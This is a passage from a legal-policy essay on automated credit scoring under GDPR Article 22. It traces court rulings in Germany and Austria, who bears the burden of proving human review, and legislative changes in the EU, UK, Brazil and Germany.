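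Instead of adopting this list, the Court of Justice required that the explanation let CK understand the reasons for the decision before she gives her point of view or contests it. If the real profile differed from what Dun & Bradstreet had told her, the agency had to explain the difference. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

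*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an academic commentary, welcomes this as a first step but points out that consumers still have no direct claim to information that an agency says is secret. Going through an authority or court first can take a long time. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years after CK's victory in Vienna.

Some scores may also be hard to explain, even for an agency willing to do so. According to Blasek's slides, SCHUFA had more than 250 criteria for six industry scores. The slides also quote a description of over 100 criteria, some of them difficult to explain. SCHUFA replaced its scoring method in March 2026.

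Even a perfect explanation from the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, would cover only why CK's score was low. The phone company chose the minimum score for a €10 contract. CK needs to know both the reasons for her score and the phone company's minimum to decide whether to dispute her data or look for a company with a lower cut-off.

### Refused within a minute

An Austrian decision of 25 September 2025 examined both halves. The complainant had hired a service to find him electricity and gas contracts, and in October 2023 it filled in an online form for him at the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. He got one email welcoming him as a customer and, within the same minute, another refusing him because of his credit rating. The supplier told him to direct any questions to KSV1870, the credit agency whose score it had looked up.

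The privacy organisation noyb took up his case and wrote in its announcement of the complaint, *Unsere Wasserkraft & KSV 1870*, that the agency and its customers seemed to be passing responsibility for individual review back and forth. The two firms' statements support this. The agency told the authority that its score was only a recommendation and that it had no power over the supplier's choice. It also said in its privacy notice that the assessment was up to the business partner alone. The supplier did not mention automated decisions in its own notice, and when the complainant asked how it had decided, it referred him to the agency's information.

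The Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, found that the supplier and the agency had each made a decision under Article 22. The supplier had refused the customer and admitted that no human took part, and no person could have checked his documents, looked up a score, decided and written to him in one minute. The agency's score counted as a decision because it was the decisive and perhaps the only criterion for the refusal. A letter from the supplier suggested that it automatically refused anyone with a score of 400 or more, where a higher score means a higher risk. The customer said his was 403.

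The supplier argued that the refusal had not affected him significantly, since he had found another contract. The authority disagreed because the other contract was more expensive and had taken him time to find, and because household energy is a basic need.

The agency's decision was unlawful because the agency had no consent, no contract with the complainant and no statute that authorised its scoring. The authority forbade it to calculate scores about him for automated decisions unless he consents. But the authority allowed the supplier's refusal as necessary for entering into a contract. The supplier receives between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month. At half an hour each, checking 6,000 by hand would take 3,000 hours, the work of about 18 full-time employees, and the authority thought this was more than the company could reasonably bear. Both firms had also failed to inform the complainant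 properly and now owed him an explanation.

The calculation seems too generous to the supplier because it assumes that a person would have to check every application, including those the software would accept. If the software accepted customers on its own and a person reviewed only the proposed refusals, the work would shrink to the share of applicants with poor scores, a figure missing from the reasoning. Basing necessity on volume is also awkward, because it gives the firms with the most applicants the best excuse for not reviewing any of them.

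The result is also peculiar because the supplier could lawfully base an automated refusal on a score that the agency could not lawfully produce. To keep such a system, a supplier might ask every applicant to consent to the scoring, but people who need electricity may not feel free to refuse.

The complainant did get some human attention, but from the supplier and the agency separately. In January 2024, nearly three months after the refusal, the supplier offered him a contract on other terms, but he had already signed with a competitor. The authority considered that this offer satisfied his right to human intervention. The agency rechecked his score by hand only after he sent a letter in February, and set it at a lower and therefore better value. When two firms share a decision, different people have the power to correct the score and to offer the contract.

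noyb (2025) noted that the decision was not final and expected the firms to appeal. Another authority acted five days later against a firm that had automated its own refusals. As datenschutz notizen reports, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 because it had rejected credit card applications without human intervention and answered the applicants' questions with boilerplate.

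### Has the loophole closed?

Genicot welcomes the SCHUFA ruling because it gives Article 22 an effective scope, and thinks it matters wherever one organisation uses a score or profile that another produced. Applicants can now hold the agency responsible for the score. The agency has to find a legal basis for it, minimise errors and explain it, which only the agency can do. Treating the score as the decision closes the part of the loophole that concerned information.

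Under the ruling, whether a score is a decision depends on what somebody else later does with it, an oddity Genicot also points out. SCHUFA might send the same number to two banks. If the first refuses everyone below a threshold and the second treats the number as one factor among many, SCHUFA has made a decision only in the first case. Yet the GDPR requires SCHUFA to inform people about automated decisions in advance, before it can know how a bank will use the score. An agency could forbid its customers by contract to rely heavily on its scores, but it cannot see whether loan officers obey. It is unfair to make a firm's compliance depend on conduct it neither controls nor observes.

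Genicot suggests treating credit agencies' scores as decisions in every case, and mentions the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which obliges agencies to disclose scores and the key factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used. Genicot's approach would give agencies certainty about their duties to inform. But it goes rather far as a reading of Article 22, because it would also prohibit, unless an exception applies, a score that a bank files and never looks at. Pfitzer (2026) explains in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* that Germany's Federal Court of Justice has meanwhile taken a middle course. The court held that calculating the score is already the decision, but that it affects the person significantly only if a third party relies on the score. Courts may presume such reliance when a refusal follows soon after.

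The objection that the ruling leaves the bank's own review unexamined seems to me the stronger one, though it concerns what the Court omitted rather than what it held. A bank could even try to use SCHUFA to argue that the agency made the decision, that the bank's clerk merely carried it out, and that any complaint therefore belongs with the agency. The Austrian authority did not allow the supplier this argument, because it examined each firm's conduct separately. That approach follows from paragraph 63 and from Article 22 itself, which does not limit a case to one decision, so the agency's responsibility comes on top of the bank's. But the Austrian case was easy in this respect, because the supplier conceded that no employee had been involved, and so there was no need to define a meaningful review.

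### Hiring scores

The ruling concerns credit, but little of its reasoning is specific to loans. *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das Scoring*, a paper from the German think tank cep, describes credit scoring as a special form of profiling, and the Court cited online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a decision. Suppose a testing company rates applicants from its own database and sells the ratings to employers. If an employer rejects nearly everyone with a red rating, the testing company has made a decision about those people, whatever the employer's manager did afterwards. A candidate rated amber whose answers the manager read might also have a claim, if he can show that the rating, rather than her judgment of his answers, kept him out.

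The candidate's position is weaker if the employer runs the software itself, or if the testing company only processes data on the employer's instructions. The case then no longer involves three parties, and the employer can obtain and pass on the information that the bank in SCHUFA lacked. The Court's broad definition of a decision would still cover an internal rating, but its argument about circumvention would not apply. If courts extend the ruling to internal ratings anyway, an employer whose managers conscientiously review every candidate will need an exception under Article 22 as soon as they rely heavily on the software. Otherwise, a candidate's rights will depend on whether his rating came from inside or outside the company, which he can hardly know and has no reason to care about.

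The phrase "in almost all cases" is also a poor test for hiring. If 200 people apply for ten interview places and half of them have a low rating, a manager who never looked at the ratings would on average invite five low-rated applicants and reject the other 95. A low rating would then precede rejection in almost all cases without having had any influence. A court has to compare the low-rated applicants with the high-rated ones. If the high-rated applicants get nine or ten of the places every time, the rating probably plays a determining role, or else it measures something the manager independently looks for. In lending, where rejection is not the usual outcome, a very high refusal rate among people with low scores is stronger evidence that the score influenced the decision.

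### Fraud flags

A fraud flag is a warning, usually from software, that a customer or transaction looks suspicious. Firms buy these as well as credit scores. SCHUFA (2026) announced that compliance and fraud prevention were the fastest-growing parts of its group's business in 2025, when the group's revenue passed €300 million for the first time.

Unlike a low score, a flag often starts an inquiry, and the SCHUFA test turns on how that inquiry usually ends. If a bank's investigators clear half of the flagged customers, the flag has not determined the final decision. If they confirm nearly every flag, the flag probably has determined it, and the firm that produced the flag has made a decision of its own. A temporary block is a separate matter, since software may impose it before any investigator looks at the case.

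A firm whose flags are decisive then needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. Recital 71 mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which EU or national law may authorise automated decisions, but a legislature still has to pass such a law and include safeguards. A firm's legitimate interest in preventing fraud can justify sharing data. In *Zulässigkeit der Übermittlung der Positivdaten* (2025), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's Federal Court of Justice, accepted that interest as a basis for phone companies to pass basic customer details to a credit agency. But it is not among the Article 22 exceptions, so a lawful transfer does not make an automated decision based on the data lawful.

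The ruling does not help when a human raised the flag. Suppose an investigator at one bank concludes, after a hurried look, that a customer has committed fraud, and enters her in a database that other banks consult. A second bank sees the entry and closes her account. Even if the entry was decisive, it was not an automated decision by the database, because a person made the accusation. The customer gets a human decision from the second bank only if its own employee looked into the accusation rather than merely acting on it, and the court did not specify in SCHUFA how thoroughly the employee must look.

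## Who has to prove that a human did not really decide

The applicant whose credit record still lists a repaid debt has a clear right to an explanation from her bank only if its decision was solely automated. To show that it was, she needs the kind of information she was asking the bank for: whether anyone opened her file, what that person could see, and whether they could have approved the loan anyway.

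A credit agency adds a second firm to the circle, which Blasek diagrams. The SCHUFA ruling made the agency answerable where the lender draws strongly on its score. But whether the lender does so is again a fact about the lender's internal process, and the Court of Justice left national courts to establish it in each case.

In a German civil suit, the outcome can depend on who has to prove that a human did not really decide. The court relies on what the parties assert and prove, and a claimant who cannot prove a fact their claim depends on loses, just as if that fact were untrue.

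### How the German courts split

Three regional courts required little proof from claimants, according to PayTechLaw. The Leipzig court went furthest in May 2024, holding that an abstract risk of lenders drawing strongly on the score was enough, so the claimant did not have to prove anything about a particular bank. In March 2025 the Bamberg court inferred that the score was a "clearly determining decision-making criterion" from its commercial use and from letters that banks had written. The court forbade SCHUFA to produce and pass on the claimant's score by purely automated means, and awarded €1,000 in damages.

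A month later the court in Bayreuth adopted a rebuttable presumption that the score had been decisive, so SCHUFA had to show otherwise. It relied on SCHUFA's central place in the credit market and on the fact that businesses pay for its scores. The court reasoned that in highly automated mass business a negative SCHUFA result almost always leads to a refusal, although other factors may count when the loan is large. The claimant had also documented specific refusals, some of which mentioned the score. SCHUFA did not rebut the presumption, and the court awarded €3,000 for several violations. SCHUFA announced that it would appeal all three judgments.

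Other regional courts had dismissed similar claims, and the higher regional courts that heard appeals mostly demanded specific proof. The fullest statement of their view is OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), an order from the higher regional court (Oberlandesgericht, or OLG) in Nuremberg. In July 2022 the agency had reported the claimant to three credit institutions as a "very critical risk" and put the probability that he would pay at 1.93% or 3.92%. He wanted the court to stop the agency from scoring him by purely automated means, order an explanation and award him at least €5,000. His evidence was an email about a refused overdraft, a refused property loan, and the general experience that people with bad scores do not get credit.

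The Nuremberg court held that the claimant had to prove that a lender had drawn strongly on the score, under the ordinary rule that each party proves the facts that favour it. German procedure softens this rule with a secondary burden. If the claimant cannot know what happened and the defendant can, the defendant has to describe it. The court refused to impose this burden on the scoring agency because it has no more insight into its customers' decisions than the claimant has.

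The court also did not think the known facts suggested that the score had led the bank to refuse credit. The agency had also told the bank about the applicant's two payment defaults and his entry in the register of debtors, which would normally be enough for a bank to refuse credit. When he applied for the property loan, the agency had sent the register entries but no score. The court added that lenders also look at income and assets, on which the agency has no data.

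This is convincing about the man's two refusals, but the wider reasoning is weaker. The court did not accept the claimant's general experience of how banks treat bad scores, but then relied on general assumptions of its own. It found it obvious that income and assets matter most for a loan, and supposed that lenders pay more attention to specific defaults than to a statistical forecast. It did not cite a bank's description of its own process for either point.

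The court also took as given that the agency did not know how its customers used the score. But according to the same order, the agency's contracts forbid customers from basing their decisions exclusively on the score. The agency could presumably also require them by contract to record how they used a score and to disclose this in a dispute.

The order also set a low standard for the human. It required more than formal involvement by a person with the necessary information and competence, but that person only had to pick out results that looked implausible. An applicant could therefore prove that nobody had read her file and still lose, because someone was scanning the list for odd results and hers looked normal.

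Other higher courts ruled similarly. OLG München (2025) required claimants to show concretely that a contracting partner's decision had rested at least largely on the score. The higher regional court in Bamberg, which hears appeals from the regional courts in Bamberg and Bayreuth, went further in January 2026. According to the headnotes of OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), the automated decision must take legal effect directly, without a third party intervening on its own responsibility. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the SCHUFA ruling, in which a bank received the score and then issued the refusal.

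The Nuremberg judges announced that they intended to dismiss the appeal without a hearing because they thought it obviously hopeless and of no fundamental importance. Sixteen months later, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the same issue and disagreed with them.

### The rulings of 21 October 2026

The Federal Court of Justice decided four parallel cases that day, one of which Pfitzer describes in detail. In October 2023, SCHUFA sent a man a table of all the scores it had passed to its customers in the previous twelve months. For inquiries from a single bank, the probability that he would pay ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter contained no explanation for the range. The regional court in Chemnitz dismissed his claim for an explanation. On appeal, the higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weight of the criteria that influenced the score most and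 to explain how informative the score was. The Dresden judges thought it irrelevant whether the score had harmed him.

The Federal Court of Justice considered this a mistake. It set aside the parts of the four appeal judgments that went against SCHUFA and sent the cases back to Dresden. A person can demand an explanation of the calculation only if the score affected him significantly, which requires that a third party drew strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. The man may therefore have no right to an explanation of his "base score". SCHUFA says it calculates this score only to inform the person concerned and does not send it to anyone, and the Dresden court now has to find out whether that is true.

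In principle, the claimant still has to prove that the third party relied on the score. But he now only needs to show that the agency sent a score to a company and that this company, or an affiliated one, made an adverse decision about a contract soon afterwards. The court then presumes that the decision was largely due to the agency's score, and the agency has to cast doubt on this.

The Federal Court of Justice derived the presumption from the EU principle of effectiveness, under which national procedure must not make it practically impossible to enforce a right under EU law. It observed that none of the three parties involved has all the information. The Nuremberg court had observed much the same and concluded that the claimant should bear the consequences. The Federal Court of Justice's conclusion is more sensible, because the agency has a business relationship with the bank and can ask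 it what happened.

An outsider can also prove these two facts. SCHUFA's letter lists the scores it sent, and the refusal is dated. The applicant with the repaid debt could show a court both documents without knowing anything about how her bank decides, so the circularity does not block her claim against the agency.

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, describes the rule as a reversal of the burden of proof. This is slightly too strong, because the agency does not have to prove that the score was unimportant. It could probably defeat the presumption with credible evidence that the bank refused because the applicant had lost her job. A general argument would not be enough. The court was not persuaded by the point that banking law requires lenders to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty does not show how much weight lenders give the score in practice. The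 court expressly departed from the stricter standards of six higher courts, including those in Munich and Nuremberg.

If the man in the Dresden case is entitled to an explanation, SCHUFA's letter from 2023 was not sufficient. In it, SCHUFA rated kinds of data on a scale from "++" to "--" without making clear how it arrived at the ratings or weighted them against each other. SCHUFA also has to address obvious discrepancies, such as the widely different scores for the same bank. It does not have to explain how scientifically robust its model is.

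Reports differed on who had won. Nicolas (2026) wrote in the headline of *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the court had decided in favour of the data collectors. Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, found that the ruling brought clarity but also higher hurdles, while Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, emphasised that proof was now easier for consumers. These accounts differ mostly in what they compare the ruling with. Claimants are worse off than under the Dresden judgments, which required no harm at all, but much better off than they would have been in Munich or Nuremberg. For now, SCHUFA does not have to tell the four claimants anything more. But lower civil courts will follow the Federal Court's standard, so the easier proof probably matters more than SCHUFA's successful appeal.

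Hubrig mainly objects that the right now arises only after the damage is done. Someone who wants to check her score before she looks for a flat cannot demand the full explanation until a landlord has already chosen another tenant. The rule also depends on people noticing that a decision went against them. The contented customer in Bygrave's example does not know that his loan offer is wrong, so he has no reason to question it.

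The presumption also covers only the score's influence on the bank, not whether the loan officer read the file. The ruling does not directly help a claimant who wants to show that the bank's own decision was solely automated, or a job candidate whose employer runs its own software.

### What an authority can find out

A civil claimant has only the documents that the firms send her. A data protection authority can order a controller to provide information, and German administrative courts establish the facts themselves. This may partly explain why the court in Wiesbaden had much less trouble with the determining role when it ruled on 19 November 2025 in OQ's case, the one that had gone to Luxembourg.

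According to PPC Land, the Wiesbaden court knew that OQ had applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan in July 2018. It also knew that TeamBank had told the authority that it obtains a SCHUFA score for every application and that the score influences its assessment at several stages. TeamBank maintained that the score was only one factor among many, alongside income and existing debts, which is roughly how the Nuremberg court assumed banks decide. The Wiesbaden court found TeamBank's reliance on the score sufficient even if other factors had also affected the refusal.

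The court had particularly useful evidence that TeamBank used a scorecard made specially for its EasyCredit loans, which attract riskier borrowers than ordinary bank lending. A bank that needs its own scorecard because the standard score predicts too little for its customers will struggle to argue that the resulting score has little influence on its decisions. An individual claimant would have been very unlikely to learn about the scorecard from a refusal letter. Most lenders may not have such a scorecard, so a case against one of them would need other evidence.

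OQ's route was slow, and its result was limited. She asked SCHUFA for an explanation in August 2018, and the authority first sided with SCHUFA. More than seven years after her request, the court required the authority to act, but let it choose the measures and allowed appeals, including one directly to the Federal Administrative Court.

Austrian claimants have also gone through the data protection authority. In the case of the electricity customer whom a supplier refused within a minute, the supplier admitted that no human took part, so the authority did not have to presume it. PPC Land also mentions an August 2025 ruling in which Austria's Federal Administrative Court required the credit agency KSV1870 to explain the scoring procedure it had actually applied. Such rulings are not always final. In June 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court set aside, as wrong in substance, a November 2025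 judgment of the Federal Administrative Court in another dispute about access to data. That dispute was therefore open again five years after the person concerned first asked for the data, in April 2021.

### Unfounded claims and unprovable rights

The strict courts faced a real problem. Under the Leipzig test, anyone in SCHUFA's database could sue without having been refused anything. The Nuremberg claimant demanded thousands of euros, although his recorded defaults were enough to explain at least one of his refusals. If courts award damages based on general experience, bringing many nearly identical suits becomes worthwhile, and the agency has to defend each one with facts that only its customers have.

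The presumption of October 2026 reduces this problem because it applies when somebody sent a score and a decision followed. The Nuremberg claimant would still fail on the property loan, because the agency had not sent a score for it. But the presumption will also cover many people whose score made no difference. SCHUFA handles about 320,000 inquiries a day, according to PPC Land. If one in twenty ended in a refusal, 16,000 people a day could invoke the presumption, including those the bank turned down because they had no income.

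How much a court's mistake matters depends on what the claimant can demand. If the court wrongly presumes that the score was decisive, and the claimant only wants an explanation, the agency has to explain a score to someone it did not harm. That should not be very expensive, since SCHUFA's new scoring method uses twelve criteria with published points. If the court wrongly refuses to presume this, a person with a false entry in her record may never find out why she keeps being turned down. The second mistake is worse, and it would be common under the strict rule, because hardly any claimant can obtain a bank's internal records.

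The case for a presumption is weaker when a claimant seeks damages or an order to stop automated scoring, because a mistaken presumption would make the agency pay for a loss it did not cause or stop it from producing a score that harmed nobody. The Federal Court of Justice developed its rule for claims to an explanation, where its argument that the right would otherwise have no practical effect is most persuasive. A claimant who has received the explanation has better evidence for any further claim, so a court can reasonably expect her to prove more. The Bayreuth court did award damages on a presumption, but it had refusal letters that mentioned the score.

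### Making the controller prove the review

According to PayTechLaw, individuals have so far sued only SCHUFA and not the businesses that use its scores. This is a little surprising, because the bank is the one that knows whether anyone reviewed the application. The Nuremberg court pointed out that Article 22 binds recipients of a score in any case.

A suit against the bank would allow a simpler rule. Under the accountability principle in Article 5(2) GDPR, a controller must comply with the basic principles of data protection, such as lawfulness and transparency, and be able to demonstrate that it does. In December 2023, in a case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice relied on this principle to make the controller prove that its security measures had been appropriate. By the same reasoning, a bank that wants to avoid Article 22 on the ground that a loan officer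 decided would have to prove that he did. The bank can keep records of his decision, whereas the applicant would have to prove that he made none, without having been there.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal came close to this in 2023, when Uber lost because it could not show enough of what its risk team had done. PayTechLaw similarly advises German lenders that don't want the score to play a determining role to document how much weight they gave it compared with other criteria, and which humans were involved.

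One can object that accountability concerns compliance with rules that apply, while the bank's position is that Article 22 does not apply to it. A firm does not ordinarily have to prove that it is outside a prohibition, and the Court of Justice has not settled whether this holds for human review. Still, the bank is asserting a fact about its own staff to avoid a duty. Under the European guidelines, controllers should already record in their impact assessments how much humans take part, so asking the bank for evidence does not seem unfair.

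A full reversal of the burden of proof could be hard on small organisations, which may review cases carefully without writing much down. Courts could adapt the German presumption instead. Once the applicant showed that the bank ran software on her application and refused it soon afterwards, the bank would have to describe its review. A short note by the loan officer about the repaid debt might be enough. The bank would lose if it could produce only the clerk's name and the time of his click.

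Any such rule gives organisations a reason to produce records, and a clerk who clicks "confirm" without reading can just as easily tick a box saying he considered all the relevant data. Courts would therefore have to ask for evidence that is harder to produce without a review, such as reasons that refer to the particular file, a conversation with the applicant, or refusals that the officer reversed. Figures on many decisions can also help, as a later section explains. An applicant does not have those figures, but her bank has them or could easily collect them, which is another reason to put the burden of proof on the bank.

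## Rewriting the right in law while keeping its name

Courts and authorities have to apply the right as the legislature wrote it, but the legislature can rewrite it. Changing which decisions the right covers, its exceptions or the review a person can ask for can take away nearly as much as repealing it, and attracts much less attention. Since 2018, lawmakers in Brazil, Germany, the UK and the EU have made or proposed such changes, and each time a provision on automated decisions stayed in the law.

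### The Commission's proposal for Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording for Article 22. The current article gives a person the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects, and makes exceptions for a contract, a statute or explicit consent. In the Commission's version, those three exceptions become the only conditions under which such a decision "may be based solely on automated processing".

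EDRi's *Beyond Simplification*, a position paper from a network of digital rights organisations, objects that the change turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The two are logically very close. A rule that allows something only in three cases forbids it in all others, and the Court of Justice already reads the current article as a prohibition in principle. The difference would matter in doubtful cases, because courts usually interpret exceptions to a right narrowly and would have less reason to do so if the article no longer stated a right.

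The Commission's second change, which matters more, added that an automated decision can count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Under the European guidelines, automation is not necessary if the organisation has another effective and less intrusive way to reach the same goal. A bank with twelve loan applications a day and two idle loan officers would struggle to meet that test. Under the Commission's clause, the bank could ignore the officers. Under the accompanying recital, controllers were to choose the less intrusive of several equally effective *automated* solutions, so the bank would only have to compare programs with each other, not with a loan officer.

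It is unclear what "necessary" would still mean. Perhaps the bank would only have to show that it needs to make a decision about the applicant before it lends. Every lender has to decide whom to lend to, and every employer whom to hire, so on that reading the contract exception would cover most of the private decisions for which people want Article 22. EDRi also considers the test circular, because a firm can design its service around automated answers and then cite that design as the reason it needs automation.

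When the Austrian electricity supplier refused a customer within a minute, the authority accepted the automated refusal only because the supplier had thousands of applications a month to check. Under the Commission's clause, a supplier with sixty applications a month could presumably automate just as freely.

The Commission's stated aim was legal certainty, and it is hard to predict the outcome of a test that depends on how many staff a firm could reasonably hire. The Commission also meant to keep the safeguards, including human intervention on request, but its drafting was careless. The proposal merged the first two paragraphs of Article 22 but left the third unchanged, although it attaches the safeguards to cases listed in "paragraph 2". Courts would probably have corrected the reference.

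### Changes outside Article 22

Two other parts of the package would have affected automated decisions without mentioning them prominently. One concerned the right of access, which people use to find out how a decision about them was made. The Commission wanted to let controllers refuse or charge for a request from someone who abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The loan applicant asks about her score because she wants a loan, and the Uber drivers wanted information that could help in disputes about work and pay. A controller could have tried to call either purpose an abuse.

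The other change concerned the definition of personal data. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. Suppose a scoring company receives only coded records, and the bank alone knows whose they are. The company could calculate scores that decide who gets a loan, yet argue that it was not processing personal data and that neither the GDPR nor the SCHUFA ruling applied to it. EDRi makes the general point that data outside the GDPR lose all its protections, including the restrictions on automated decisions.

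The data protection authorities directed much of their public criticism at this definition. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed it in a joint opinion. The Supervisor warned that it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

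### What the member states kept

The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, first dropped the amendment to Article 22. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EDRi welcomed this in March as one of several improvements but still wanted the whole package rejected. A month later, a milder version of the amendment returned. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, attributes the new text to demands from several delegations. The new text restores the right and leaves the GDPR's exceptions unchanged, but puts the point about human alternatives into recital 38.

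| | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council presidency, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | A right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions | Solely automated decisions allowed only under three conditions | A right, with three exceptions |
| Contract exception | The decision must be necessary for the contract | The same, even if a human could make the decision | As in the GDPR today |
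| Recital on human alternatives | None | A human alternative does not rule out automation | Automation need not be the only way to make the decision |

A recital is not binding and cannot override an article, but judges use recitals to interpret vague words such as "necessary". In SCHUFA the Court of Justice relied partly on recital 71 to decide what a "decision" was. A judge deciding whether the bank should have used its two idle loan officers would find an answer in recital 38 that favours the bank. So although the presidency's version restores the wording critics had defended, it would still have much of the effect they had objected to.

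The member states did remove other problems. They kept the existing definition of personal data. In May the Council of the EU (2026) circulated a draft that attaches the safeguards to the renumbered exceptions. The draft also requires a controller who refuses an access request as abusive to show that the person who made it had an abusive intention.

On 21 October 2026, the governments agreed on their negotiating position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Unless the governments changed Article 22 again between May and October, they will defend the version with the recital.

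The European Parliament has yet to agree its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027, and the two institutions can negotiate a final text only after that. In June 2026 two parliamentary committees published a joint draft report that largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members' amendments could still change those safeguards, and noyb's *Ranking* analyses more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and electronic privacy. The present Article 22 still applies.

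### The UK's general permission

The UK has gone further than the Commission proposed. Since 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a controller no longer needs a contract, a statute or explicit consent for most solely automated decisions with significant effects. An ordinary legal basis for using the data is enough, including the controller's own legitimate interests. A British bank can therefore let software refuse loans without having to show that automation is necessary.

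In return, the bank must give the applicant information about the decision, let her make representations, arrange human intervention if she wants it, and let her contest the result. These safeguards apply whichever legal basis the bank chose, which is simpler than the EU's system of separate safeguards for separate exceptions. But they apply only if the decision lacked meaningful human involvement.

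Two prohibitions remain. A controller may not make a solely automated significant decision based even partly on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, unless the person has explicitly consented or two conditions are met. The decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and there must be a substantial public interest in using the data. The second prohibition applies to organisations that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis for purposes such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies. They do not have to weigh their interest against the person's, but they may not leave significant decisions to software alone.

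The first prohibition protects someone whose insurer asks about her heart condition, but it does much less for someone whose insurer uses her postcode and occupation, even if these are good predictors of health or ethnic origin. Lawyers could dispute whether an inference about her health or ethnic origin is itself sensitive data, and she would first have to learn that the insurer had made it.

Ministers can also change the reach of the safeguards by regulation. They can specify what counts as meaningful involvement and which decisions count as having a similarly significant effect. Parliament must approve these regulations but cannot amend them. If a minister specified that losing a gig-work account for a week was not significant, a driver suspended for a week would lose the safeguards, even though the wording of the articles granting them had not changed.

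### Brazil's review without a reviewer

Article 20 of Brazil's 2018 general data protection law, the LGPD, let people request a review of solely automated decisions that affected their interests, including decisions about their credit and consumer profiles. The law never prohibited such decisions. The article originally required a review "por pessoa natural" (by a natural person), but President Temer removed those three words by a provisional measure in December 2018, before the law took effect.

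Congress tried to restore the requirement in 2019 when it turned the measure into permanent law. Its version left the details to the national data protection authority, which was to take account of an organisation's size and the volume of data it handled. President Bolsonaro vetoed the provision, arguing that it would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and harm credit analysis. Congress did not override the veto.

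Brazilians can therefore still demand a review, but the law does not require a human to carry it out. If the woman with the repaid debt lived in São Paulo, her bank could run her application through software again. A different program with better data might find the mistake, but the same program with the same record would repeat it. The bank could then tell her that it had reviewed the decision, even though no employee had looked at it.

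Article 20 would still entitle her to clear information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision, subject to trade secrets. If a company withholds information on that ground, the authority may audit its system for discrimination. In December 2024 the Brazilian Senate passed an AI bill that included a right to human review for people affected by high-risk systems.

### Germany's planned exception for scoring

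Germany cannot rewrite Article 22 by itself, but it can use the exception for decisions authorised by national law. After the SCHUFA ruling cast doubt on the legal basis for credit scoring, the federal government proposed adding section 37a to the Federal Data Protection Act in February 2024. It would have authorised scores that predict a person's behaviour, for use in decisions about a contract with her, and credit agencies' scores of her ability and willingness to pay.

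The government attached conditions that Article 22 does not contain. Scores could not have used sensitive data, a person's name or address, information from social networks, or payments into and out of a bank account. The person scored could also have learned which criteria had influenced the score most and how they were weighted. Someone with a good payment record in a poor neighbourhood might well have been better off under section 37a than under an unenforced prohibition. But scores that met the conditions would no longer have fallen under the prohibition, and agencies would have gained the legal basis that the Court of Justice found they needed.

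The bill lapsed when the Bundestag's term ended early in 2025. The existing section 37, on insurance, is a narrower exception. It lets an insurer decide a claim automatically when granting what the person asked for. An insurer that applies binding fee rules for medical treatment may also refuse part of a claim automatically, but must then offer human intervention, so human attention goes to people who have something to complain about.

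### The case for automating openly

Reformers can argue that prohibiting automated decisions encourages companies to disguise them. A bank that may automate only under narrow exceptions has a reason to make a clerk sign off on the software's output and call the result a human decision. If it could automate openly, it could tell an applicant that software refused her, explain why, and let her contest the refusal with a person.

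Open automation may also make better use of a bank's loan officers. Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 applicants a month and its officers have fifty hours to spend on them. If they must look at every refusal before it goes out, they have three minutes for each. If the software refuses people openly and fifty of them ask for a review, the officers have an hour for each and can look at the receipt for the repaid debt. This review probably helps those fifty applicants more than a three-minute one would have.

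The other 950 applicants get nothing from it unless they realise that something is wrong and complain. Some will not know that their records contain errors, and others will not have the time or confidence to complain. Under open automation, these applicants lose something valuable if the officers would have used those three minutes to catch obvious mistakes, but almost nothing if the officers would have just clicked "confirm" a thousand times.

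The argument is strongest for a law like the UK's, which requires human intervention after an automated decision. It doesn't support Brazil's change at all, because Brazil removed the human from the review. Even in the UK, allowing automated decisions reduces the temptation to pretend that a human made them, but doesn't end it. A British bank no longer needs a clerk to get around a prohibition, but it can still avoid the safeguards if the clerk's click passes as meaningful involvement.

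### Which words to defend

Campaigns to protect a right naturally focus on the sentence that declares it, which guides judges in doubtful cases, but other provisions also determine how much the right protects people. Brazil's right lost most of its value when the law stopped specifying who does the review. The Council's drafts restored the declaration in Article 22, but a recital weakened the necessity test. The reach of the UK safeguards depends on two definitions that ministers can adjust.

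A better way to check an amendment is to follow one refused applicant through the old and new texts and compare what she could demand, from whom, and what she would have to prove. This also reveals changes made elsewhere in the law, such as those to the definition of personal data or the right of access. It can also show that a reform helps her. A loan applicant might gain from the UK's rules if her bank used to present automated decisions as a clerk's and now admits that it automates them.

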